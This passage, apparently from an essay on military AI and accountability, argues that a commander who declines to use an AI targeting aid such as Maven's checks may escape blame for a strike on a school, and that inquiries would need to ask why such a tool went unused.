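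The argument holds only if the system is better, and the people who want to use it will usually say that it is. Filler himself holds that a simple, predictable system may be preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. A commander also cannot be expected to know that a tool would have saved lives if the tests are secret or the supplier ran them. But where there is good evidence that a tool would save lives, there is no reason to presume that a commander who refuses it is blameless.

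A commander can also avoid blame by refusing to use AI. If he leaves Maven's new checks off, there is no warning for investigators to find, and he can truthfully say he was never warned that the building was a school. An inquiry that examined only his response to the AI's advice would not blame him. Investigators would also have to ask why he didn't use a tool that could have warned him.
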